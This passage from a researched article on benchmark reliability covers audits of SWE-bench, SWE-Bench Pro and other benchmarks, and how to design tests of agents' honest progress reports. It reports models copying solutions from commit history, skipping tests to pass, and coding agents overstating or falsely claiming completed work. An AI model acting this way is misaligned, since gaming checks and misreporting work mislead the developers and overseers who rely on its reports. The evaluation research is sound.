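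Codex also worked without any correction from a person, whereas even a careless user would normally paste an error message back and ask for a fix. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) tested how much this helps. They asked Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini Code Assist to write 50 small programs in each of four languages, then ran each program in a clean container. On the first attempt, 96% of Claude Code's JavaScript programs ran, but only 18% of its Java programs did. The researchers then pasted the errors back by hand for up to ten rounds, though most repairs took no more than three. All of Claude Code's programs eventually ran, as did all of Codex's except 6% of those in C++.

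Those were new, self-contained programs, such as spell checkers and file converters, which are probably easier to set up than existing projects with years of history. Still, a few rounds of feedback might have fixed many of the 61 tasks whose environments didn't build. Such feedback wouldn't help with duplicates or new features labelled as bugs, because neither produces an error message.

Finally, Bouzenia and Pradel wrote both the specifications and the criteria. They revised the specifications up to six times in response to BenchMeUp's own language-model judges, and they acknowledge that their knowledge of the pipeline may have made these texts easier for it to process. The pipeline enforces three of the criteria (unique, complete and builds) during construction, so its perfect record on them is expected. These criteria still matter, since nobody can use a task that doesn't build. Two other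 criteria, meeting the specification's conditions and producing the expected outcome, depend more on how the agents interpret the specification, and they account for 15 of BenchMeUp's 18 rejected tasks.

The figure of 10 in 200 therefore comes from one cheap model that received instructions once and no corrections. A builder who uses a current frontier model and responds to its errors would probably get a much larger share of usable tasks.

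### What the pipeline still got wrong

Eleven of BenchMeUp's 18 rejected tasks were in issue reproduction. Most of those that broke the specification's conditions came from projects with fewer than the required 20 merged pull requests (code contributions that a project has accepted). Four others didn't meet the basic requirement for this kind of task, that the test for the issue must fail before the developers' change and pass after it. These four still passed replay, presumably because replay runs checks that the construction agent has written. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' full system, 52 of 54 projects passed a clean run on the agent's own checks, but only 49 also passed the test that came with the benchmark.

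Bouzenia and Pradel also inspected 40 tasks by hand, ten of each kind. Three were invalid, all of them in issue reproduction. In two, the construction agent had written its own description of the problem instead of using the original report's text. In the third, the reference test exercised a helper function unrelated to the report. A script can easily miss faults like these, so the true number of sound tasks may be somewhat below 180. The sample is small, so even if it is treated as random, the true share of invalid tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

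Six of the 40 had a defective check script, the command that combines the results of the other commands to determine whether an answer is correct. The script accepted patches that marked the test for the bug as skipped, because no test failed. The separate command for running tests correctly reported that no test had run. A harness that relied on the check script would pass any model that disabled the test instead of fixing the bug.

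When Bouzenia and Pradel ran existing tools on the 196 packaged tasks, they found seven of the tasks unusable. Some had broken after construction because of changes outside the container, such as build files disappearing from the internet or a newer version of pip, Python's package installer, being incompatible with the task. Replaying a task once on the day it is built can't detect these later failures, but saving a snapshot of the finished container would prevent them.

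A new container on the same machine also can't show whether a task depends on the hardware. Bouzenia and Pradel used one machine for everything, including the compiler tasks, which depend on running times. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed 740 reference solutions from three published benchmarks about making code faster, using four types of cloud machine. All but six could be scored on every machine, but only 461 met their benchmark's rule for a valid task in every replay. In SWE-Perf, one of the three benchmarks, only 11 of 140 met the rule every time, because many of the reference solutions barely changed the running time.

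A task can also meet all seven criteria without measuring the intended ability. *EnactToM* (2026) tests whether agents can work out what their teammates know. In early versions, the agent that generated the tasks sometimes included instructions about whom to ask and what to pass on. The tested agents passed nearly every time by following these instructions, without having to work out what their teammates knew.

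## How many errors carefully built benchmarks contain

Benchmarks that people built slowly and paid experts then reviewed also contain many faulty tasks. A benchmark built quickly with agents should therefore be judged against these, errors included, rather than against a perfect one. OpenAI has done much of the error counting for two of the best-known coding benchmarks.

### Three reviewers for every task

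The original SWE-bench collected its tasks automatically from the histories of software projects, and some of them were nearly impossible. One task is based on a bug report that scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion that the model can't see.

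OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened out such tasks. Three developers independently rated each of 1,699 tasks on whether the bug report was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A severe rating from any one of the three removed the task. OpenAI knew that this rule would discard some sound tasks, but wanted more confidence in the rest. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the remainder for SWE-bench Verified, which it released in August 2024. By one outside estimate, the labelling cost more than $170,000 and took about 2,265 hours, or about four and a half hours for each task in the final set.

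The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had material faults. In 49 of them, including the Pylint task, the tests required code details that the instructions don't mention. Another 26 tested behaviour that the instructions leave out. One of these comes from a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three bugs. The instructions describe only one, but the tests check all three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of both these faults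 and contamination, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

These were largely the same two kinds of fault the developers had looked for in 2024. The developers probably missed some because they had few good solutions to compare with the tests. GPT-4o solved only 33.2% of the finished set at the time, so a failed attempt usually meant the model hadn't fixed the bug. Once models solve most tasks, a repeated failure is a much better sign that the task is faulty.

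### What 82 faulty tasks imply about all 500

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the audit, which were chosen because o3 often failed them. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so this was a good way to find such tests, but it also made the faulty share much higher in the sample than in the rest of the benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, would be faulty. The true share is at least that high, but the audit can't show how much higher. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

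The same problem arises whenever auditors start from questions that systems failed. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects a benchmark of questions about long documents. Its developers checked questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. They acknowledge that this method finds wrong answers in the benchmark efficiently but doesn't measure the error rate of the whole benchmark.

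The floor also depends on the reviewers being right about the 82 tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which could mean that the reviewers were too strict. OpenAI attributes this to contamination and has direct evidence in at least one case. A Django task requires an `edit_only` parameter that its instructions don't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

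False passes are another reason to think the true share is higher, because they occur on tasks that models pass, and OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of the original projects to review solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many. Not every rejection indicates a false pass, since a maintainer can reject working code for its style. The models also had only one attempt, while human developers usually get feedback and revise.

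### The audit of the replacement

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but its tasks also come from a program that searches the histories of software projects. In July 2026, five months after recommending it, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks. The audit worked as follows:

1. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
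2. Agents based on Codex investigated each flagged task. They could run its tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that a programmer could work out. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
3. In parallel, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

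OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. Two, overly strict tests and underspecified instructions, had already been found in SWE-bench Verified. The others were tests with low coverage, which let incomplete solutions pass, and misleading instructions, which point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of misleading instructions from the book catalogue Open Library. The instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

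OpenAI estimated from the two counts that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

Models had meanwhile reached 80.3% on this benchmark, passing about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken ones. With the agents' lower count of broken tasks, the minimum is 56. Low test coverage could account for some of these passes, and lucky guesses about unstated details for others. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June, after it found that models also cheated by copying the solution from a project's commit history.

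### Why auditors disagree

An independent auditor also checked all of SWE-Bench Pro and judged 15% to 24% of its tasks to be unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. OpenAI's figure of 30% is higher partly because it counts tasks with low coverage as broken, even though they can still be solved. Without the tasks whose main fault was low coverage, OpenAI's figures fall to 23.3% for the agents and 24.7% for the engineers, close to the top of the independent auditor's range. The rest of the gap may come from borderline cases, where reviewers disagree about whether a good programmer would infer an unstated requirement.

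A second independent auditor used Claude to examine 100 tasks chosen at random and found that lenient tests were the most common fault. OpenAI's filter may have missed many tasks with this fault, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are unlikely to reveal a test that accepts incorrect solutions. Neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

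The random sample also included a task whose tests require a bug. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, once had an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of". The developers later fixed it, but the task uses the tests from before the fix. One test checks whether 3 "is not one of" a list that doesn't contain 3 and expects "false", so a model that writes the operator correctly fails.

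The disagreements are even larger for BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions in ordinary language into database queries. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random tasks by hand and found the reference answer wrong in 34% of them. Earlier audits of BIRD's development set found error rates of 6.9% and 50.1%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in method and in what auditors count as an error. For instance, the reference answer to an ambiguous question may fit one reading but not another.

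Careful re-annotation doesn't necessarily remove the errors. BIRD's developers released a corrected version in November 2025, after a review led by five doctoral students and industry engineers, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues found. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports 16 more invalid questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that researchers had already revised. A statistical method picked out suspicious questions, and an expert checked them. Many of GSM8K's answer keys subtract the same amount each time when the problem describes a constant percentage change, such as yearly depreciation.

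Some benchmarks contain far fewer errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compares a sample of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with labels from an earlier expert review. The review covered 373 of the sampled questions, and the experts marked nine of them as flawed.

| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | How the auditors chose them | Faulty share of those reviewed | What follows for the whole set |
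|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 373 | Overlap between two subsets | 2.4% | Probably low, but the overlap may not be typical |
| BIRD, development set | 200 | At random | 34% | About 27% to 41%, allowing for chance |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | Tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% | At least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 286 | Tasks flagged by an automated filter | 70% (agents) or 87% (engineers) | At least 27% or 34% |

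A single average of these rates would mean little because a multiple-choice question has only one stored answer to get wrong, while a coding task has instructions, an environment and perhaps dozens of tests that all have to agree. For a new coding benchmark, the two SWE-bench descendants are the closest comparison. A draft with faults in a fifth of its tasks has about the same error rate as they do, which is still too high for many uses.

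### DeepSWE and Senior SWE-Bench

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks from the company Datacurve. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) presents them as original engineering tasks with no published solution for a model to find. Kim (2026) ran every reference solution through its own grader and reported in *Auditing DeepSWE*, five days after the May 2026 release, that four had failed. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests gave unstable results or the environments had changed since Datacurve built them.

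Kim's first run failed all 113 because Kim's machine lacked software that the harness needs. A hurried auditor could have wrongly reported that the whole benchmark was broken.

Datacurve released a revision in June that, according to *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), removed unstable tests and repaired tasks that had broken when other software changed. The order of the top models stayed the same and most scores moved by a few points, although Gemini 3.5 Flash gained nine. Four failures in 113 is a low rate, but it covers only one kind of fault. A reference solution can pass its own tests even if those tests would reject every other correct solution.

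Luu (2026), in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, raises a different objection, about coverage. At the same effort setting, GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on 57 of DeepSWE's tasks and worse on 22, and the two tied on 34. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the models were equally good, so GPT-5.5 is probably better at this kind of task. Luu asks who else should care. Only four of the 79 tasks that separated the models were in Rust, the language Luu often uses coding agents for, and only one of those vaguely resembled anything Luu had done in the past year. Another programmer might find more of the tasks familiar, but a reader can't assume that the ranking carries over to other work just because the tasks are real and the grading is sound.

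Luu found more serious problems in Senior SWE-Bench, which Snorkel AI, a company that produces data for AI developers, released in July 2026 with university researchers. Its headline score counts "tasteful" solutions, which must work, score above a threshold for code quality and be less than twice as long as the reference solution. In one task the reference replaces a single line, which counts as two changed lines, so a tasteful solution can have at most three. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code that does the same thing as the reference but spread it over several lines for readability, so the benchmark wrongly rejected it as untasteful.

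An LLM judge scores the code quality, and its verdicts are unstable. Luu had a coding agent regrade existing solutions written by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ten times each, using what appeared to be the original judge model. The new verdict on tastefulness differed from the official one 23% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the number of solutions rated tasteful fell by more than half for both models. Luu doesn't claim to know which judge is more accurate, so these results show how inconsistent the verdicts are, not how many are wrong.

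### How much of these benchmarks AI wrote

The documents don't support counting Luu's findings as evidence about AI-built benchmarks. Datacurve describes its tasks as original, which means that nobody copied them from existing fixes, but a person could write an original task with or without an agent.

Henry Ehrenberg, the lead researcher on Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), explains that its tasks and reference solutions come from real code changes by experienced contributors to each project. Experts wrote fixed tests and general instructions for testing each new feature. When a model submits a solution, an AI agent follows those instructions to write tests that fit the submitted code. Automated checks helped refine the tasks, and members of the research team reviewed every task.

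AI does much of the grading in Senior SWE-Bench, while people seem to have made most of the design decisions, including the length limit that Opus 4.7's solution failed. AI may well have written some of the reference solutions too, since the code changes date from February 2026 or later, when many developers were already using coding agents.

Ehrenberg reports one failure that came directly from relying on an agent. The team had assumed that a strong coding agent could write the necessary tests from a single prompt, but the agents made many different kinds of mistakes, and most of the research effort went into making this step reliable. Someone who vibe-codes a benchmark makes the same assumption, usually without a research team to discover that it's wrong.

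ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, is one of the rare benchmarks for which it is clear who wrote the tests. Models rebuild existing programs, as in MirrorCode, and an agent wrote the tests that grade the results. Each test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* reports that problems remained in the released tasks, and describes new controls for duplicated tests, faulty environments, unfair requirements and ways to cheat. Vetto has a commercial interest in finding faults, because it offers a competing set of tasks. Even an exact count of ProgramBench's errors wouldn't show whether people would have made fewer, without a hand-written set of tests for the same programs.

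### What the error rates can't settle

Auditors seldom record who or what wrote each part of a task, so their error rates can't show whether AI builds tasks worse than people do. The label "human-built" is also imprecise. In SWE-bench, programmers wrote the bug reports, fixes and tests for their colleagues, and a program turned them into tasks. Nobody designed those tasks as a fair test for a model. OpenAI blames this method for many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro, since developers write tests to check one particular change and not every valid alternative. An agent that collects tasks from the same projects will inherit those faults, even if it does its own work well.

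The error rates of Bouzenia and Pradel's AI pipeline and SWE-Bench Pro, 7.5% and 30%, aren't directly comparable because the tasks were checked differently. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected a sample of their own benchmarks by hand, against their own specifications. OpenAI used models' failed attempts to guide its search for errors in SWE-Bench Pro and gave each suspicious task to five engineers. With the same scrutiny, the pipeline's rate could be higher than 7.5%.

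A fair comparison would give human builders and agents the same specification, then have auditors review both sets without knowing who built which. An easier first step would be to record whether a person or an agent wrote each task and grader, so that auditors could compare the two within a single benchmark. These records could go in the audit trail that Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues should come with every leaderboard.

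## Deciding what to measure and choosing tasks that represent it

Before an agent generates any tasks, the benchmark's builder should write down what ability the score is meant to measure, what results would count against that interpretation, and what population of situations the tasks should represent. Otherwise, the agent will decide these things by default through the tasks it writes. An auditor can find a broken test without this information, but can't judge whether the tasks are the right ones.

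Builders probably skip the second decision most often. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks from measurement theory. Scores on several tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a bug-fixing benchmark ranks models in the same order as a trivia quiz, it may only be measuring their general capability.

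### What 445 published benchmarks left undefined

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well benchmark papers handle these decisions. Keyword searches and a language model narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models and answered 21 questions about each, such as whether it defined the ability being measured and where its tasks came from. The answers involved a lot of judgement, and when a second expert answered the questions for 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

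Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, but experts disagree about the meaning of nearly half of the defined terms, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. While 17.1% defined a space of possible tasks and sampled from it at random, 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. These were peer-reviewed papers from 2024 or earlier, so an agent-built benchmark with a vague definition would not be unusual.

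Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and all of them apply in some form to a benchmark that an agent builds.

| Recommendation | What it means when an agent does the building |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | A person approves the definition, including what it leaves out |
| Measure only that ability | Look for demands the agent has added, such as an unusual output format |
| Choose representative tasks | Give the agent a list of situations to cover as well as a number of tasks |
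| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Record the source of every task and any known faults in that source |
| Prepare for contamination | Compare new tasks with public ones and keep some unpublished |
| Compare models statistically | Don't count five versions of one task as five independent tasks |
| Analyse the errors | Check whether models fail because they lack the ability or for some other reason |
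| Justify the claim | Explain how the tasks support the benchmark's title, or choose a narrower title |

Their example of the last point is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but less clearly a test of "logical reasoning", the broader ability that people sometimes interpret it as measuring.

### How generated tasks become too narrow

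A coding agent may write 200 tasks that are variations on far fewer ideas. Suppose it writes five versions of each of 40 ideas, and the model being tested always passes or fails all five versions together. The score is then as noisy as a score from 40 independent tasks. If the model passes half of them, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for 200 independent tasks.

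*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) explains why this happens. A model doesn't remember earlier batches, so each new one returns to the most probable ideas, as Codex's duplicate compiler tasks illustrated. Raising the randomness of the model's word choices changes the wording more than the ideas. Switching models may not help much either. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that even models from different companies gave similar answers to open-ended requests.

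Filtering out bad tasks can narrow a benchmark further. *YourBench* (2025) is a tool that generates questions from documents. When people checked about 2,000 of its questions, around 85% were valid after filtering, but models whose questions were more often valid tended to produce less varied ones.

Agents also favour material that is easy to write about. In an operating systems course with 25 students, *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) found that exam questions written with a language model's help stayed closer to the textbook than the instructors' own. Students scored lower on the model-assisted questions, so they weren't easier.

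A related problem arises when the same model writes both a task and its answer. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked three models to write texts in Bemba and Aymara, which the models handle poorly. When a model also had to supply an English translation, it wrote texts that were easier to translate. A coding agent that writes tasks together with reference solutions may likewise produce tasks it can already solve and leave out the hard ones that a benchmark most needs.

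Other tasks give away the answer through the wording or length of their options. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) describes generated quiz questions in which every option except the correct one contained a negation. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) reports that lengthening the correct option raised models' scores.

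A simple test for such clues is to show a model only the answer options. If it still picks the right one, the question may be faulty, but the model may also have inferred the question from the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that when models answered a set of science questions correctly, they had worked out the missing question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered incorrectly. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore counts a question as flawed only if the model picks the right option without reconstructing the question. Coding tasks have no answer options, but a file name or a comment can also give away the solution.

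Finally, builders favour tasks that are easy to grade. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks with a US government list of occupations. Most of the tasks involved computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US jobs. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, even though both are mostly done on computers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to builders preferring fields where instructions are easy to write and results easy to verify. A coding agent told to produce tasks with automatic tests will probably favour the same fields.

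Wang and colleagues measure a benchmark's coverage as the share of work categories in the list that its tasks reach. WebShop, which has 12,251 online shopping tasks, covers 8.7% of the categories, while GDPval covers 47.8% with 220 tasks. A single task is enough to cover a category, so high coverage doesn't mean that a benchmark tests each category well.

### Model-written evaluations

An early set of generated questions had several of these faults. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had language models write questions about other models' tendencies. Part of their dataset consists of about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as power-seeking and self-preservation. People wrote roughly a third of these questions and models wrote the rest, with crowd workers checking a sample.

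Researchers who re-examined these questions in 2024 found that some model-written ones had "(CORRECT)" or a hint printed next to an answer. Others contained stray formatting tags or had answer options but no question. Some questions appeared more than ten times, and in two categories, including power seeking, the whole answer key was inverted.

Models also behaved differently depending on whether a human or a model wrote the questions. Within a category, Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the answer that indicated the tendency differed by an average of 23 percentage points between the two sets. For power seeking, the rate was 25% on human-written questions and 88% on model-written ones. An inverted answer key would make a rate of 12% appear as 88%, so it could explain much of this gap, but most other categories also showed significant differences.

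An LLM judge gave the human-written questions an average quality score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. LLM judges may prefer text written by models, but the researchers also read the human-written questions and found faults in them.

The researchers then generated new questions with a 2024 model, telling it to write about the main topics they had extracted from the human-written questions. The gap in behaviour shrank to 2 or 3 points, but using the better model wasn't enough to achieve this without the topics. The researchers used the human topics only as a reference point and left them out of their final dataset, because those topics didn't cover everything of interest either.

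Even better-written questions would only ask a model what it would do, and a model that picks the modest answer may still act differently when it has real tools. In the self-awareness categories, many of the "unaware" answers were remarks that only a human would make, such as loving spicy food. A model can avoid those just by not posing as a person, which is a much weaker ability than self-awareness.

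### Whether models do better on questions they wrote

If a builder uses one model to write a benchmark and then ranks that model against others, the comparison may be unfair. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this self-bias for seven models. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group, so that benchmarks of different difficulty could be compared, and subtracted the same ratio on a human-written benchmark:

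self-bias = (accuracy ÷ group average, on the model's own questions) − (accuracy ÷ group average, on human-written questions)

A model that scores 5% above average on human-written questions and 15% above average on questions it wrote has a self-bias of 0.10. The seven models had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this bias to wrong answer keys, which accounted for 67% of it in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake while writing the key tends to repeat it while taking the test, and the grader marks the repeated mistake as correct. The choice of topics and the writing style account for the rest. The split is approximate because another model was used in place of the human annotators.

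Xu and colleagues found self-bias in translation, a task they tested without an answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four languages that they handled poorly, translated all the models' texts into English, and graded the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first. With chat prompts in English or Korean, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias, but GPT-4.1 showed about as much as it did with Bemba.

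Relying on English as protection would be risky, because the chat prompts had no answer key either, and wrong keys were the main cause of the problem in Yuan and colleagues' English-language tests. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes in answer keys. Taking a coding benchmark's reference solutions from real repairs avoids part of the problem. The risk is greater when an agent invents the task, the solution and the tests together.

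Using several models to write the questions helps. Yuan and colleagues had models rephrase each other's questions and correct each other's answer keys, then combined the results. Average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30% more tokens. It doesn't add situations that all the models miss, so the builder still needs a list of situations from another source.

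### A specification for honest progress reports

Suppose that a builder wants a benchmark that "tests whether a coding agent gives honest progress reports". A usable specification could begin like this:

- **Ability:** At the end of a coding session, the agent claims only what its own records support, and it discloses any gaps that those records reveal. The quality of the work itself doesn't count.
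- **Evidence against this reading:** An agent gets a high score by always reporting failure, the scores simply follow coding ability, or the ranking disagrees with other tests that compare reports with records.
- **Population:** Final reports to developers at the end of real coding sessions. Reports to other agents and general explanations of how a tool works are excluded.

The first point separates an agent's honesty from its success, as does *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents. *AgentSWE* counts an agent's report as supported if it accurately describes the tests the agent ran, even if the agent's work later fails hidden tests.

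Defining the population requires data on what real reports get wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between developers and coding agents. In a random sample of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate collection, they classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, 13.3% misreported observations such as a count or a test result, 12.4% gave faulty technical explanations, and 8.3% credited work to the wrong file, component or version. The shares total more than 100% because some claims had more than one fault.

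These four kinds of claim can be the rows of a coverage grid, a table of the situations a benchmark should include. Yang and colleagues also distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go beyond what the records establish. These are the first two columns, and the third is for cases where the good news is true. Most of the examples below are adapted from their cases, and the numbers show how many of the 120 tasks go in each cell.

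| What the agent reports on | The records support the good news | The records contradict it | The records leave it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | A code check covered every file and found no errors (8) | The agent's notes say 14 to-do items, but the folder has ten (8) | The log shows that a check ran, but not whether it found errors (8) |
| Where the work went | The fix is in the version now running (8) | The agent pushed the fix after the pull request had merged (8) | The service is healthy, but the log doesn't name the version (8) |
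| What the work achieved | The repaired feature passes a full test (16) | The agent updated one form but not the other controls on the page (16) | A plugin passes a test with a simulated service, but nobody has tried the real one (16) |
| Why something happened | Switching off one component, and nothing else, stops the fault (8) | A log contains the message that the agent's explanation rules out (8) | There is no sound, and several components could be responsible (8) |

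If the builder allocated tasks strictly by Yang and colleagues' shares, the four rows would get about 15, 10, 81 and 14 tasks. The second row would then have only three or four tasks per cell, too few to learn much from. The builder therefore puts at least eight tasks in every cell and adds the remaining 24 to the third row, where most of the known problems are.

The overall score should then weight the rows by their real shares, because the grid includes extra tasks from the rarer rows. Suppose a model reports honestly on 60% of the tasks in the third row and 90% of the others. A plain average gives 78%. With the third row given its real weight of 67%, the score is 0.67 × 60% + 0.33 × 90%, or about 70%.

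These weights are provisional because they come from false claims that users noticed, and users may overlook a wrong explanation more easily than a broken feature. They also reflect how often each kind of claim goes wrong, not how often agents make it. Classifying all the claims in a random sample of reports would give better weights.

The grid also leaves out features such as programming language, session length and project type. A separate row for every combination would require thousands of tasks, so the builder can spread these features across the cells and check that no language, session length or project type appears in only one column. If every long session were also a failed one, the score would depend on the ability to handle long sessions as well as on honesty.

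Another difficulty is that an agent's own actions determine which cell a task ends up in. The builder can hold the records constant by starting from a saved, almost finished session, but agents may report differently on work they did themselves. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) chose the more realistic approach in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Their OverclaimBench asks agents to review a set of files, then compares each agent's report with a record of the files it opened. Across twelve models, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

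OverclaimBench has only five scenarios, all of them file reviews, so it mainly tests one cell of the grid, claims of complete work that the records contradict. Smyth and colleagues made the sets of files large and complicated, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates they measured to all agent work. The benchmark provides good support for a narrow claim about demanding file reviews, but it would not support a title like "honest progress reports".

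### What a one-line prompt would leave out

An agent asked only to "write 120 tasks that test whether a coding agent gives honest progress reports" would probably write many variations on one situation, in which a test fails and the tested agent has to say so. This case is the most obvious and among the easiest to grade. It belongs in the middle column of the grid, and an agent that always reports failure would get a perfect score on a set made up of such tasks. On the full grid, that agent would fail the 40 tasks in the first column and could score at most 67%.

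The problems in the right-hand column would also be easy to miss, because nothing has visibly gone wrong. *AgentSWE* found this kind of problem in four of the six unsupported reports from its tasks on creating new agents. In those four, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that a program worked on both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

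The prompt also doesn't require the tested agent to do any work, so the coding agent could write multiple-choice questions about whether a model would admit a mistake. Those would have the same weakness as the 2022 questions. A builder can still try the one-line prompt and sort the results into the grid, since the empty cells show what the coding agent left out.

### Where generation helps

Once the grid exists, an agent is useful for filling its rare cells. Only 3 of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified got the source of some information wrong. At that rate, a builder would have to check about 900 claims to find eight real examples, but an agent can construct eight directly.

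Agents can also produce controlled variants, which are hard to find in real data. For the plugin in the grid, an agent could write three versions of the same session, one where the plugin works with the real service, one where it hangs, and one where nobody has tried it. If everything else stays the same, any change in the tested agent's report is a response to that one fact. Smyth and colleagues ran a similar check on the defects they planted in their files. They removed each defect and confirmed that a model reviewing the relevant files no longer reported it.

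Variants can also reveal how much a score depends on accidental features of the tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, where the numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. An agent can rewrite such problems with larger numbers, or reword the instructions without changing the task. All versions of a problem should count as one task in the uncertainty estimate, for the reason given earlier.

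A builder who fills the rare cells with generated tasks and the common ones with real sessions won't be able to tell whether a low score in a rare cell comes from the situation or from the way an agent wrote the task. To find out, the builder can put both kinds of task in at least one common cell and compare the results. If models behave as differently on the two kinds as Claude 3 Haiku did on the two sets of questions, the builder should work out why before combining them in one score.

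## Checking each task and its grader against known answers

A benchmark can cover all the right situations and still give misleading scores if its graders make mistakes. The simplest way to find these mistakes is to submit answers that the builder already knows are right or wrong and check whether the grader scores them correctly. Once someone has written the answers, running them usually takes minutes, and the builder can run them again after every change to the task.

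This table lists the checks in order, using the Django task as an example. The bug let usernames end with an invisible line break, and the developers fixed both the ASCII and Unicode validators.

| Check | Example for the Django task | Required result | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | The developers' change to both validators | Pass | A broken environment, an unstable test, or a test that contradicts the solution |
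| No work | The untouched code, or the same code with one new comment | Fail | A grader that gives credit for nothing |
| A different correct solution | The old pattern plus a separate check for line breaks | Pass | Tests that are too strict |
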